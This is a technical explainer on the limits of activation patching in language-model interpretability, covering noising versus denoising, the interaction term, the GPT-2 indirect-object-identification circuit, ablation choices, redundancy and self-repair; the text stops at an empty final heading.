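# Limits of activation patching when a computation is spread over many components

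## What activation patching does and what it assumes

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces one internal value (an activation) with the value it took on a different input, and lets the rest of the computation continue. If the output changes a lot, the researcher infers that this part plays a causal role in the behaviour. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into mechanisms people can understand. It is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis.

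The last of these names, mediation analysis, comes from causal inference, where the method splits a treatment's effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that goes around it. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied it to gender bias in language models. The paper replaced a profession such as "nurse" with "man" and measured how much of the change in output passed through individual neurons and attention heads. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used a version of it to find where a model recalls facts. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used patching to map a whole mechanism in a small language model, which has been the field's test case since.

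Researchers have since automated the search and learned to estimate patching effects from gradients, but the basic experiment is still widely used. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) call patching and its derivatives the field's de facto standard for causal attribution. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) uses patching to study how language models read code, and *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) uses it to study how they track groups of entities. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as one of the key methods for finding mechanisms.

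### A network that adds things up

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, turns each token of text (a word or a piece of one) into a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer holds two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between token positions, and an MLP layer (a multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward network) transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither kind overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, slightly simplified, a layer that receives the stream x does this:

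x(mid) = x + the sum of the outputs of all its heads, each computed from x

x(next) = x(mid) + the output of its MLP, computed from x(mid)

After the last layer, the stream equals the starting vector plus the output of every component. The model converts this sum into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into a probability for each possible next token.

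Components add their outputs to the residual stream, but they read from it nonlinearly. An attention head computes its attention weights with a softmax, a function that turns raw scores into positive weights that sum to one. An MLP passes its input through a nonlinear activation function. A normalisation step, which Zhang and colleagues omit from their equations for simplicity, also rescales the stream. Changing an early component's output therefore alters the input to every later component, and how those components respond depends on what else the stream contains. Patching measures the component's direct contribution and this downstream response together, which is its advantage over inspecting only what the component writes, but can also make the result hard to interpret.

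### The running example

Wang and colleagues studied indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model with 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The usual measure of success is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such sentences generated from 15 templates, GPT-2 small averaged a logit difference of 3.56 and preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task because the answer is a single token and the templates vary in controlled ways. It reports an accuracy of only 79.7%, though the two percentages may not measure the same thing.

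A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that together carry out something close to this procedure. The table lists each head by layer and number, counting from zero.

| Group | Heads | Role in the task |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
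| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and write its position |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal by another route, using the previous-token heads' output |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the final position and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" (S is the subject) |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final position, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
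| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the copying when the name movers are out of action |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Write against the name they attend to, and so lower the logit difference |

Wang and colleagues supported their labels with evidence besides patching scores. To check that the name movers copy names in general, they passed the vector of a name through each head's output weights and looked at which tokens it favoured. For all three name movers, the same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. They found the groups of heads by working backwards from the output with a refinement of activation patching that they call path patching. It changes one head's output but holds the other heads at their original values, so only the direct route from that head to a chosen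 target carries the change.

### One patch, step by step

A patching experiment needs two prompts. The clean prompt shows the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt resembles it but lacks the feature under study. For IOI, Wang and colleagues built corrupted prompts with three unrelated names, along the lines of "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The grammar is intact, but no name repeats and the sentence no longer has one plausible answer. To test head 8.6, one of the S-inhibition heads, a researcher would then:

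1. run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the output of head 8.6;
2. run the model on the clean prompt and record the logit difference between "Mary" and "John";
3. run the clean prompt again, put the saved output in place of the head's own, and let all later components recompute;
4. subtract the new logit difference from the old one.

Inserting a corrupted value into a clean run is called noising. In denoising, the researcher saves the head's output on the clean prompt, inserts it into a run on the corrupted prompt, and sees how much of the original behaviour comes back. Y denotes the logit difference.

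Noising effect = Y(clean run) − Y(clean run with the component's corrupted value)

Denoising effect = Y(corrupted run with the component's clean value) − Y(corrupted run)

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that noising tests whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. They stress that the two tests are not symmetric. For example, Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched head 8.6 on 1,000 pairs of prompts and found an average noising effect of 1.21, the largest of all 144 heads, but an average denoising effect of −0.02. This is probably because the head works by redirecting the name movers, which have no "Mary" to copy in the corrupted prompt. The difference between the two numbers measures how much the head's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model.

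A patch only reveals components that handle the difference between the two prompts, so the choice of corrupted prompt determines what the experiment can find. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the original prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that handle the landmark, while patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates those that detect the language and may not affect how the model recalls the fact. In IOI, if the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, one name still occurs twice, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that all four induction heads would then rank outside the top 26 by noising score. With three unrelated names, one of those heads ranks second.

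### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Noising is one form of ablation, which means removing a component's contribution. The network still needs a value in that place, so the researcher has to choose one.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results. They point out that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset, which zero ablation removes along with the information. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of prompts. This erases what varies across the set (which name the head is copying) and keeps what stays constant (that the head is copying a name). Wang and colleagues used this method and averaged over the three-name prompts, because an average over ordinary IOI prompts would have preserved the fact that some name is duplicated. They also averaged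 within each template, to keep the grammatical role of each position fixed. Resample ablation replaces the output with its value from a single other prompt, which makes it the same operation as noising.

Meng and colleagues instead made the corrupted run by adding random noise to the vectors of the prompt's subject. Heimersheim and Nanda note that this method has become less common, partly because a slightly lower noise level lets the model recover the right answer.

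### Circuits and faithfulness

Researchers usually use patching scores to isolate a circuit, a set of components and the connections between them that carries out a given behaviour. To test a proposed circuit, they ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains, which is called faithfulness. Wang and colleagues define faithfulness through the gap |F(M) − F(C)|, where F(M) is the whole model's average logit difference and F(C) is the average with all heads outside the circuit C ablated. For their 26-head circuit, the gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

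That figure depends as much on the method as on the circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the same 26 heads with resample ablation and found a gap of 1.44. They patched heads at every token position, whereas Wang and colleagues had worked with particular pairs of head and position. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for circuit analysis, warns that the choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of circuit discovery methods.

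A small gap also doesn't prove that the list of components is right. Wang and colleagues tested a naive circuit that left out the backup and negative name movers and had fewer induction and duplicate-token heads. Its gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. Leaving out components that lower the score can offset leaving out components that raise it. Heimersheim and Nanda regard this problem as unsolved.

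### What has to hold for a score to mean importance

A patching score measures the effect of one intervention on one set of prompts. To treat it as a measure of a component's importance, we must also assume four things: that effects are nearly additive, that few components matter, that the patched model is in a state that could occur without patching, and that one fixed output step captures the behaviour.

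The argument for additivity is that the residual stream is a sum of component outputs, and the logit difference corresponds to a direction in it, apart from the final normalisation. A component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 therefore adds 1 to the logit difference, whatever the other components do. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that most patching effects are additive in logits. They therefore prefer the logit difference to probability, because increasing a logit by 2 can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

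The IOI study contains evidence both for and against additivity. The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for the position of the repeated name and one for its identity. Wang and colleagues patched in versions of the heads' output with either signal altered. The resulting logit difference was close to 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the identity signal, where 1 stands for an intact signal and −1 for a reversed one. The average error was 7% of the original logit difference. However, this shows additivity only within a single group of heads. The model still did the task well with any one MLP after the first knocked out, but could not do it at all with all of them knocked out together, a failure that could not have been predicted by adding up the individual scores.

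Vig and colleagues explicitly assumed that there were no such interactions, and on their data noising and denoising gave nearly the same results. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attributed this to the prompts, which differed in a single pronoun, a change so small that the nonlinear steps had little effect.

Testing components one at a time and keeping those with the largest effects also assumes that only a few components matter. *CircuitKIT* defines a circuit as the small mechanism the model uses while the rest of the network stays largely irrelevant. Early results encouraged this assumption. According to the survey *Gender Bias in Transformer Models* (2023), Vig and colleagues found the effects of gender bias concentrated in a small part of the network, and in IOI only a handful of heads in the last layers have a large direct effect on the output. But even in IOI, some of the 26 heads each account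 for little more than 1% of the logit difference. If every contribution to a behaviour were that small, a researcher would have no obvious cutoff for deciding which components to keep. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that when many components contribute and none is decisive, a coarse measure such as accuracy may attribute the whole effect to whichever one happens to push the answer over the threshold.

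The main argument for patching with activations from real prompts is that they keep the model in a more realistic state. Vaidyanathan and colleagues observe that no input produces the value a mean-ablated head outputs. A resampled head outputs a value it computed from a real sentence, which Heimersheim and Nanda say tends to keep the model closer to its normal range. But the patched model may still combine activations in a way that no prompt would produce. For example, one head may carry a result from a sentence about Alice, Bob and Charlie while the other heads in its layer process a sentence about Mary and John. Damage to the model can also look like partial recovery in a denoising experiment. When the corrupted prompt makes the model favour the wrong name, any patch that breaks the model and flattens its preferences will raise the logit difference.

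The standard tasks satisfy the assumption about the output by design, so it is easy to overlook. Every IOI prompt stops just before the name, and a single pass through the model gives the logits for the name. Meng and colleagues likewise scored the probability of one answer to a factual prompt. When a model writes a paragraph, it runs once for every token, and each token becomes part of the input to the next run. A patch at one step can therefore change the input to all later steps, and a logit difference taken at the first step doesn't measure those later effects.

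## What a single-component score measures

Noising and denoising switch a component's output between the same two values, so when the two scores differ, as they do for head 8.6, the difference must come from the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues express this as a formula using four runs.

### Four runs and one identity

Let a be the clean prompt, a′ the corrupted prompt and M the component under test. M(a) is the output M computes on the clean prompt, and M(a′) is its output on the corrupted one. Y is again the logit difference, and the four runs are:

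- Y(a), the clean run without a patch;
- Y(a, M(a′)), the clean run with M's corrupted output inserted;
- Y(a′, M(a)), the corrupted run with M's clean output inserted;
- Y(a′), the corrupted run without a patch.

In this notation:

Noising effect = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

Denoising effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

Subtracting the denoising effect from the noising effect gives the interaction term:

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

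So the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus INT.

This is algebra and would hold for any system. Its interpretation depends on the part of the computation that goes around M, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the bypass. For an attention head, the bypass is the residual stream entering the layer plus the outputs of the layer's other heads. For an MLP, it is the stream the MLP reads from. Every component in a transformer has a bypass because each layer adds to the stream without replacing it. The bypass carries clean information during noising and corrupted information during denoising, and later components respond nonlinearly to the sum of M's output and the bypass. INT is therefore the change in M's effect when the bypass switches from corrupted to clean.

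Noising and denoising each measure a component's effect against one particular background, and the algebra gives no reason to prefer either background. The paper proves that denoising isolates the effect along paths through M, with the bypass held at its corrupted values, but this depends on which prompt we treat as the baseline. If we swap the labels "clean" and "corrupted", the two effects trade places and change sign, while INT stays the same. The paper's description of noising as containing the interaction and denoising as "pure" could therefore wrongly suggest that denoising gives the true score.

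Papers use "natural indirect effect" for two different quantities. Judea Pearl's 2001 definition keeps everything except the mediator at its baseline value, which corresponds to denoising. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, following earlier work by Robins and Greenland, calls that quantity the "pure indirect effect" and uses "natural indirect effect" for what corresponds to noising. Vaidyanathan and colleagues adopt VanderWeele's usage. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, a statistics paper, avoids the clash by distinguishing a "pure" from a "total" natural indirect effect. Outside AI, *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the same four-term formula for the interaction term under the name "mediated interaction".

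### OR, AND and sum

Three circuits show what the interaction term measures. Each has two components, A and B, which both equal 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. We patch A, so B is the bypass. The circuits' outputs are A OR B, A AND B, and A + B.

| Circuit | Y(a) | Y(a, M(a′)) | Y(a′, M(a)) | Y(a′) | Noising | Denoising | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
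| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the OR circuit, noising A alone doesn't change the output because B still supplies the 1, and vice versa. A researcher who used only noising would conclude that neither component matters, although together they determine the output. Denoising has the same problem in the AND circuit, since restoring A alone doesn't change the output while B is still corrupted. Noising and denoising give the same result only for the sum.

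*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells a medical version of the AND circuit from Pearl and Dana Mackenzie. A drug activates a protein in the body, and the two then attack the disease together. Neither the drug nor the activated protein works alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero. The treatment still works, but its entire effect comes from the interaction.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit for "Prize" when both words are present there. With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising shows that the head, the neuron and the vectors of both words are necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because the neuron's clean output already contains the result of everything before it.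 Denoising therefore tends to identify components late in a computation and can miss the earlier ones they depend on.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for these patterns in GPT-2 small. On the IOI task, they built two circuits with about the same number of connections, one by noising and one by denoising. They labelled connections found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER, their name for a sum. They then removed one or two connections leading into the same component. Removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two. Removing one OR connection did little damage, and removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one. OR connections almost always came from heads with the same function, and AND connections usually from heads with different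 functions.

These results suggest that the three patterns exist in real models, but the labels depend on where the researcher sets the cutoff. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, some ADDER connections are labelled AND. Real interactions also vary in degree, which a three-way label cannot show.

### Why the interaction grows with distance

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also derive what determines the size of the interaction term. Let δM be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δB the change in its bypass. Let Ψ be the function that turns the residual stream at that point into the final logit difference. Ψ includes every later layer. The four runs correspond to the corners of a parallelogram, reached from the corrupted stream by adding δM, δB, both or neither. If Ψ is smooth,

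INT = δMᵀ H̄ δB

|INT| ≤ ‖δM‖ × ‖δB‖ × (largest curvature of Ψ on the parallelogram)

H̄ is the average over the parallelogram of the Hessian of Ψ, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the slope of Ψ changes. The proof applies the fundamental theorem of calculus twice. The component's effect is the integral of the slope of Ψ along δM, and INT is the change in that integral as the bypass moves along δB.

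For example, suppose in one dimension that Ψ(z) = z², the corrupted stream is at 0, and the component and its bypass each move it by d. The four outputs are 4d², d², d² and 0, so INT = 4d² − d² − d² + 0 = 2d². The second derivative of z² is 2, so the formula gives the same value, 2 × d × d. Doubling the distance between the prompts quadruples the interaction, whereas doubling only the component's change would double it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched output of each of six IOI heads from its clean to its corrupted value, and found that the size of the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the change in the head's output.

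The interaction is zero if changing the prompt leaves either the component or its bypass unchanged. It is also zero if Ψ is additive over the parallelogram, which is true of every linear Ψ and some nonlinear ones. For example, Ψ(z) = z₁² + z₂² has no interaction if the component affects only z₁ and the bypass affects only z₂.

The bound shows what the interaction depends on but is little help in predicting its size. Khemais (2026) computed a similar bound on the curvature of a single layer's normalisation and MLP, using only the trained weights, in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*. On five small transformers, that bound was 650 to 2,400 times larger than the greatest curvature found by sampling. In practice, a researcher would have to measure the interaction by running both patches.

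The distance an ablation moves a component also affects comparisons between kinds of ablation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places all ablations on one scale, where +1 is a component's clean value, −1 is its value on the opposite prompt, and 0 is the midpoint. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. Swapping in the false statement's value moves it from +1 to −1, but setting it to zero moves it to −2, which is 50% farther. In the paper's experiments on four chat models, later components responded almost linearly between +1 and −1 and levelled off beyond −1. Two researchers who ablate the same neuron in different ways may therefore get different scores only because they moved it by different amounts.

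### How far the two rankings diverge

Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored every attention head by noising and by denoising on several standard tasks. They computed the Spearman rank correlation between the two lists of scores, which is 1 when the lists have the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. They used exact patching throughout, so errors in gradient estimates cannot explain the differences between the lists.

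| Task | Corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names are swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | A gendered word changes | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than (complete "from 1517 to 15" with a later year) | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
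| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The broad pattern fits the curvature argument, since agreement is highest where the prompts differ least. The two IOI rows for GPT-2 small are the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the corrupted prompt. However, using a closer prompt to make the scores agree has a drawback, because noising with swapped names does not detect the induction heads.

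The correlations probably overstate the practical disagreement somewhat. Most heads contribute almost nothing to a given task, and their order is largely noise. In the denoising ranking for IOI, head 5.9 is 32nd with a score of 0.006, and head 3.0 is 63rd with a score of 0.000. Reordering such heads lowers the correlation without changing any conclusion about the circuit. But the rankings also disagree at the top, where the scores are large.

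### Head 9.9 and what each ranking misses

Name mover 9.9 (L9H9 in the paper) is the most striking case. Its average denoising effect over 1,000 prompt pairs is +2.575, the highest of all 144 heads, while its noising effect is +0.294, which ranks 12th. The interaction term of −2.281 cancels 89% of the denoising effect. The table compares 9.9 with heads from other groups, with ranks in brackets.

| Head | Group | Denoising | Noising | INT |
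|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 (1) | +0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 (4) | +0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.214 (1) | +1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 (19) | +1.082 (2) | +1.062 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 (63) | +0.544 (5) | +0.544 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | +0.365 |

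Head 9.9 behaves much like a component of an OR circuit. Inserting its clean output into the corrupted run provides a missing "Mary" signal, while removing that output from the clean run has little effect because of how the other heads behave there. The next section considers whether those heads actually compensate for its removal.

Head 9.6 copies the right name, yet it has the third-lowest noising score in the model, because corrupting its output raises the logit difference. Ranking heads by absolute effect size would put it ninth, but would classify it as harming the task. Effects that reverse with the background also occur in medicine. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite a study of *H. pylori*, a stomach bacterium, in which drinking alcohol appeared to promote infection in younger people and prevent it in older ones.

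The early heads show the opposite problem. Induction head 5.5 has almost no denoising effect because the corrupted prompt has no repeated name for the later heads to act on. All nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads rank in the top 26 by noising score, but only 5.5 ranks in the top 26 by denoising score. The six heads with the highest denoising scores are all in layers 9 and 10, while the nine with the highest noising scores are all in layers 3 to 8.

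Keeping the top 26 heads from each list would recover 19 of the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit with noising and 14 with denoising. Combining the lists would recover 23, but would mean keeping up to 42 heads. The three missing heads, 11.2, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit difference in both experiments, so they rank near the bottom of any list that puts positive effects first.

The sign of INT does not identify a head's role by itself, so a researcher has to read it together with the denoising effect. Heads 5.5 and 10.7 both have positive interactions, but 5.5 depends on later heads to have any effect, while 10.7 is a harmful head that does less harm in the clean run. The denoising effect also varies so much across prompt pairs that its standard deviation is larger than its average for 22 of the 26 circuit heads.

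### Why compiled test models hide the problem

To check whether a circuit discovery method works, researchers need models whose circuits they already know. One source is Tracr, a compiler that turns a short human-written program into the weights of a transformer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interactions in all 129 Tracr programs in the repository of InterpBench, a benchmark for interpretability methods. In 99 of them, the size of INT was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, INT was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output.

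In a Tracr model, every variable of the program has a separate set of directions in the residual stream, at right angles to those of all the others, and an operation takes its input only from the variables it uses. Patching a component therefore affects only the operations that use its output. An interaction can arise only if one of those operations also uses another value that changes between the prompts, as when a program compares two counts. Trained models lack this separation, since a head or MLP can read whatever the stream contains. A method that relies on noising alone could do very well on most Tracr programs and still miss head 9.6 in GPT-2, so success on compiled models is weak evidence that single-component scores are reliable elsewhere.

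### Patching and ablation in a larger model

Zero ablation can disagree with patching even when there is no interaction at all. Khemais shows this with a simplified model in which each component adds a fixed direction to the residual stream with a variable strength, and the output is a linear function of the stream. Let α be the component's strength on a given prompt and β the effect on the output of one unit of strength. Then:

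Change from patching = β × (α on the donor prompt − α on the receiving prompt)

Change from zero ablation = −β × (α on the receiving prompt)

If β is 1 and the strengths are 5 and 4, patching raises the output by 1, while ablation lowers it by 4. If both strengths were 4, patching would have no effect, and ablation would still lower the output by 4. Patching measures how much the component's contribution differs between two prompts, while ablation measures its full contribution on one of them. Khemais's companion paper, *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026), proves that neither quantity bounds the other without further assumptions.

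Khemais then compared the two methods in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using five versions of the IOI task with different pairs of names. For each version, a search built a set of six components, adding one at a time from 364 heads and MLPs, to best restore the right answer when the set was patched into the corrupted run. On a scale where 1 is complete recovery, patching scored at least 0.96 in four versions and 0.673 in the fifth. Khemais then set the same six components to zero in the clean run and compared the size of that effect with the recovery from patching. The two differed by 0.224 to 0.852 across the five versions.

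This shows that the disagreement is not limited to GPT-2, but five pairs of names on one model and one task are far too few to show how common it is. Patching inserted clean values into a corrupted run, while ablation inserted zeros into a clean one, so the gap between their results combines the difference described by the simplified model with any interactions among the components. Khemais measured one such interaction, between a head and an MLP, in the three circuits that contained both, and found that it amounted to 7%, 12% and 33% of their combined individual effects. Khemais calls the overall result "genuinely mixed".

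### One score or two

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should report the interaction term (INT) as a diagnostic rather than try to eliminate it. They draw on *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015), which made the same case in medicine, where statisticians often treated the term as a nuisance. A large INT indicates that a component's score depends on the prompts and on the rest of the model. Measuring both effects takes a moderate amount of compute. For 144 heads, it requires 290 runs per pair of prompts, compared with 146 for either effect alone.

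Ranking components by importance requires one score per component. Averaging the two effects would provide one, but it would give a component of an OR circuit and a component of an AND circuit the same score of 0.5. Someone editing the model would most need to know that removing the AND component destroys the behaviour and removing the OR component causes no loss. The average discards this difference.

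A single score can still be enough for a narrow question. For example, noising alone can show which individual heads the intact model needs on ordinary prompts. Chen and colleagues tested whether combining noising and denoising improves circuit searches. Removing the resulting circuits damaged the model more than removing those found by noising alone, and repeated searches gave more consistent results. But the circuits were no more faithful, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show that their approach is better in practice.

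INT can also miss interactions, because it compares only two backgrounds, one entirely clean and one entirely corrupted, and a component can respond to a change that lies between them. Backup head 11.2 switches from harming the task to helping it once the three name movers are ablated, yet its INT is just 0.002, which would suggest that its score is safe to use. Vaidyanathan and colleagues add that INT was interpretable in the IOI circuit because the circuit's heads fall into groups with distinct functions. They expect it to be harder to interpret where many components share a function diffusely, because each INT would mix many relationships.

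## Redundancy, backups and self-repair

Activation patching relies on a counterfactual idea of causation, in which a component is a cause of the output if the output would have been different without it. Philosophers have long known cases where this test gives the wrong answer. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research inherited these failures when it adopted the test.

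### Overdetermination and preemption

The idea goes back to David Hume, and the philosopher David Lewis gave it its modern form in 1973. For Lewis, an event E depends on an event C if E would have happened had C happened, and would not have happened had C not happened. Mueller applies this definition to an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. The shattering therefore depends on neither throw, even though the throws broke the bottle. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

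Two neurons could form an OR circuit of this kind if they feed a third neuron that saturates. Suppose the third neuron's output follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve from 0 to 1. Its input is −4 when the first two are silent, and each active neuron adds 8. Its output is 0.018 with neither neuron active, 0.982 with one and almost exactly 1 with both. When both are active, removing either one lowers the output by less than 0.02, while removing both lowers it by 0.98.

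In a variant of the story, known as preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle stood. Suzy's throw is now the cause by any ordinary standard, but the bottle would have broken without it, so the breaking still doesn't depend on her throw. Mueller classifies backup heads as preemption because the first component, while active, cancels the backup's effect. He suggests that ablation would find the first component and miss the backup until a researcher removes the first. That is true only if the backup is an imperfect replacement, because with a perfect one, ablating the first component doesn't change the output either.

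Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that better single-component scores cannot solve the extreme case. Their example is a model with this output:

output = base + [q + (1 − q) × b] × w

Here q is 1 when the main component is present and 0 when it is gone, b is the backup's activation (normally 1), and w is what either of them contributes to the logits. When q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of b, so ablating the backup has no effect and the gradient with respect to b is zero. A component with no connection to the output would give the same two results. Only removing the main component distinguishes the backup from such a component, because the output then depends entirely on b.

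The proof assumes a perfectly dormant backup and a score based only on activations, gradients and single ablations. Real backups leave other traces, such as their attention patterns. In the IOI circuit, the eight backup name movers give the correct name an average of 0.19 of their attention from the final position, compared with 0.03 for other heads. Someone who already knows how name movers attend could spot them without ablating anything.

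It is less clear whether simultaneous overdetermination occurs in large language models. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated it, and that the effects of components that do the same thing usually add up, so each has a measurable share. Whether they add up probably depends on the output measure, since probability and accuracy have a ceiling, unlike the logit difference. The OR connections that Chen and colleagues later labelled in GPT-2 small are possible examples of overdetermination, but an OR label alone doesn't distinguish it from preemption.

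Mueller argues against accepting a quick search that misses a few redundant components. Networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case the search would miss the same kinds every time. Measuring continuous effect sizes doesn't remove the problem, since researchers usually apply a cutoff to get a list of causes. Like Heimersheim and Nanda, he recommends inserting activations as well as removing them. He also recommends using more varied prompts. A neuron that detects geography and another that detects politics may look interchangeable when every prompt asks for a country, but differ on other text.

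### The hiker and the boulder

Mueller also argues that counterfactual dependence is not transitive, meaning that C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder, and the survival depends on the ducking. But the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because if the boulder had never moved, the hiker would have been in no danger and would also have lived.

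A network component can have a large effect on an intermediate step that matters to the output, but almost no effect on the output itself, because a second path cancels the first. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern gave conditions that rule this out. One set requires that the component can force the intermediate step to take any of its possible values, and that every path from the component to the output runs through that step. Mueller expects networks to rarely meet these conditions, since many neurons feed into each intermediate step and many paths bypass it. The whole residual stream at a given layer could serve as the step that every path runs through, but it is too coarse to interpret.

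Mueller illustrates this problem using Pythia 70M, a small open research model. Samuel Marks and colleagues had mapped how it continues numbered lists, using learned features, which are directions in activation space that often match a recognisable concept. Their map contained a layer-3 feature for "next item in the sequence" with nothing leading into it, because the search had not considered local dependencies. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the output measure. The new search found layer-0 features for particular numbers, layer-1 features for runs of numbers and layer-2 features for increasing runs. It also found features for bracketed citations, which probably reflect the sample of text more than the way the model counts. A search that kept every local dependency would produce a graph too large to read.

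### Self-repair across models

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence that preemption extends beyond IOI. The researchers ablated whole attention layers while a model recalled facts, and found that another layer changed its contribution to compensate. Ahmad and colleagues identify the model as Chinchilla 7B, from Google DeepMind. Ablating one layer affected only a small number of later ones. The effect also appeared in models trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training and could have explained the spare capacity.

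Removing a whole layer is a drastic intervention, and factual recall is a narrow task. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text instead. They started from a head's direct effect, the amount its output adds to the logit of the correct next token without any help from later components. They then defined:

Self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

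If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda resample-ablated each head of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of the Pile, the model's training dataset, and repeated the test on other model families. They averaged the results for each head over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, to measure the head in its actual role.

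Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but on average it was partial, so ablation still lowered the logit. For a single head, the repair ranged from almost nothing to more than the original direct effect, so removing the head sometimes improved the prediction. For some heads with large direct effects, such as 20.14 in Pythia-410M, the direct effect did not clearly correlate with the change in the logit.

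Rushing and Nanda find it somewhat reassuring that repair is only partial. Circuit analysis only has to separate important components from unimportant ones, and since a few components matter far more than the rest, even a large underestimate of a component's importance would rarely cause it to be misclassified. This argument depends on importance being concentrated in a few components. If many components contribute similar small amounts, uneven repair could reorder the whole ranking.

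### Repair without a backup

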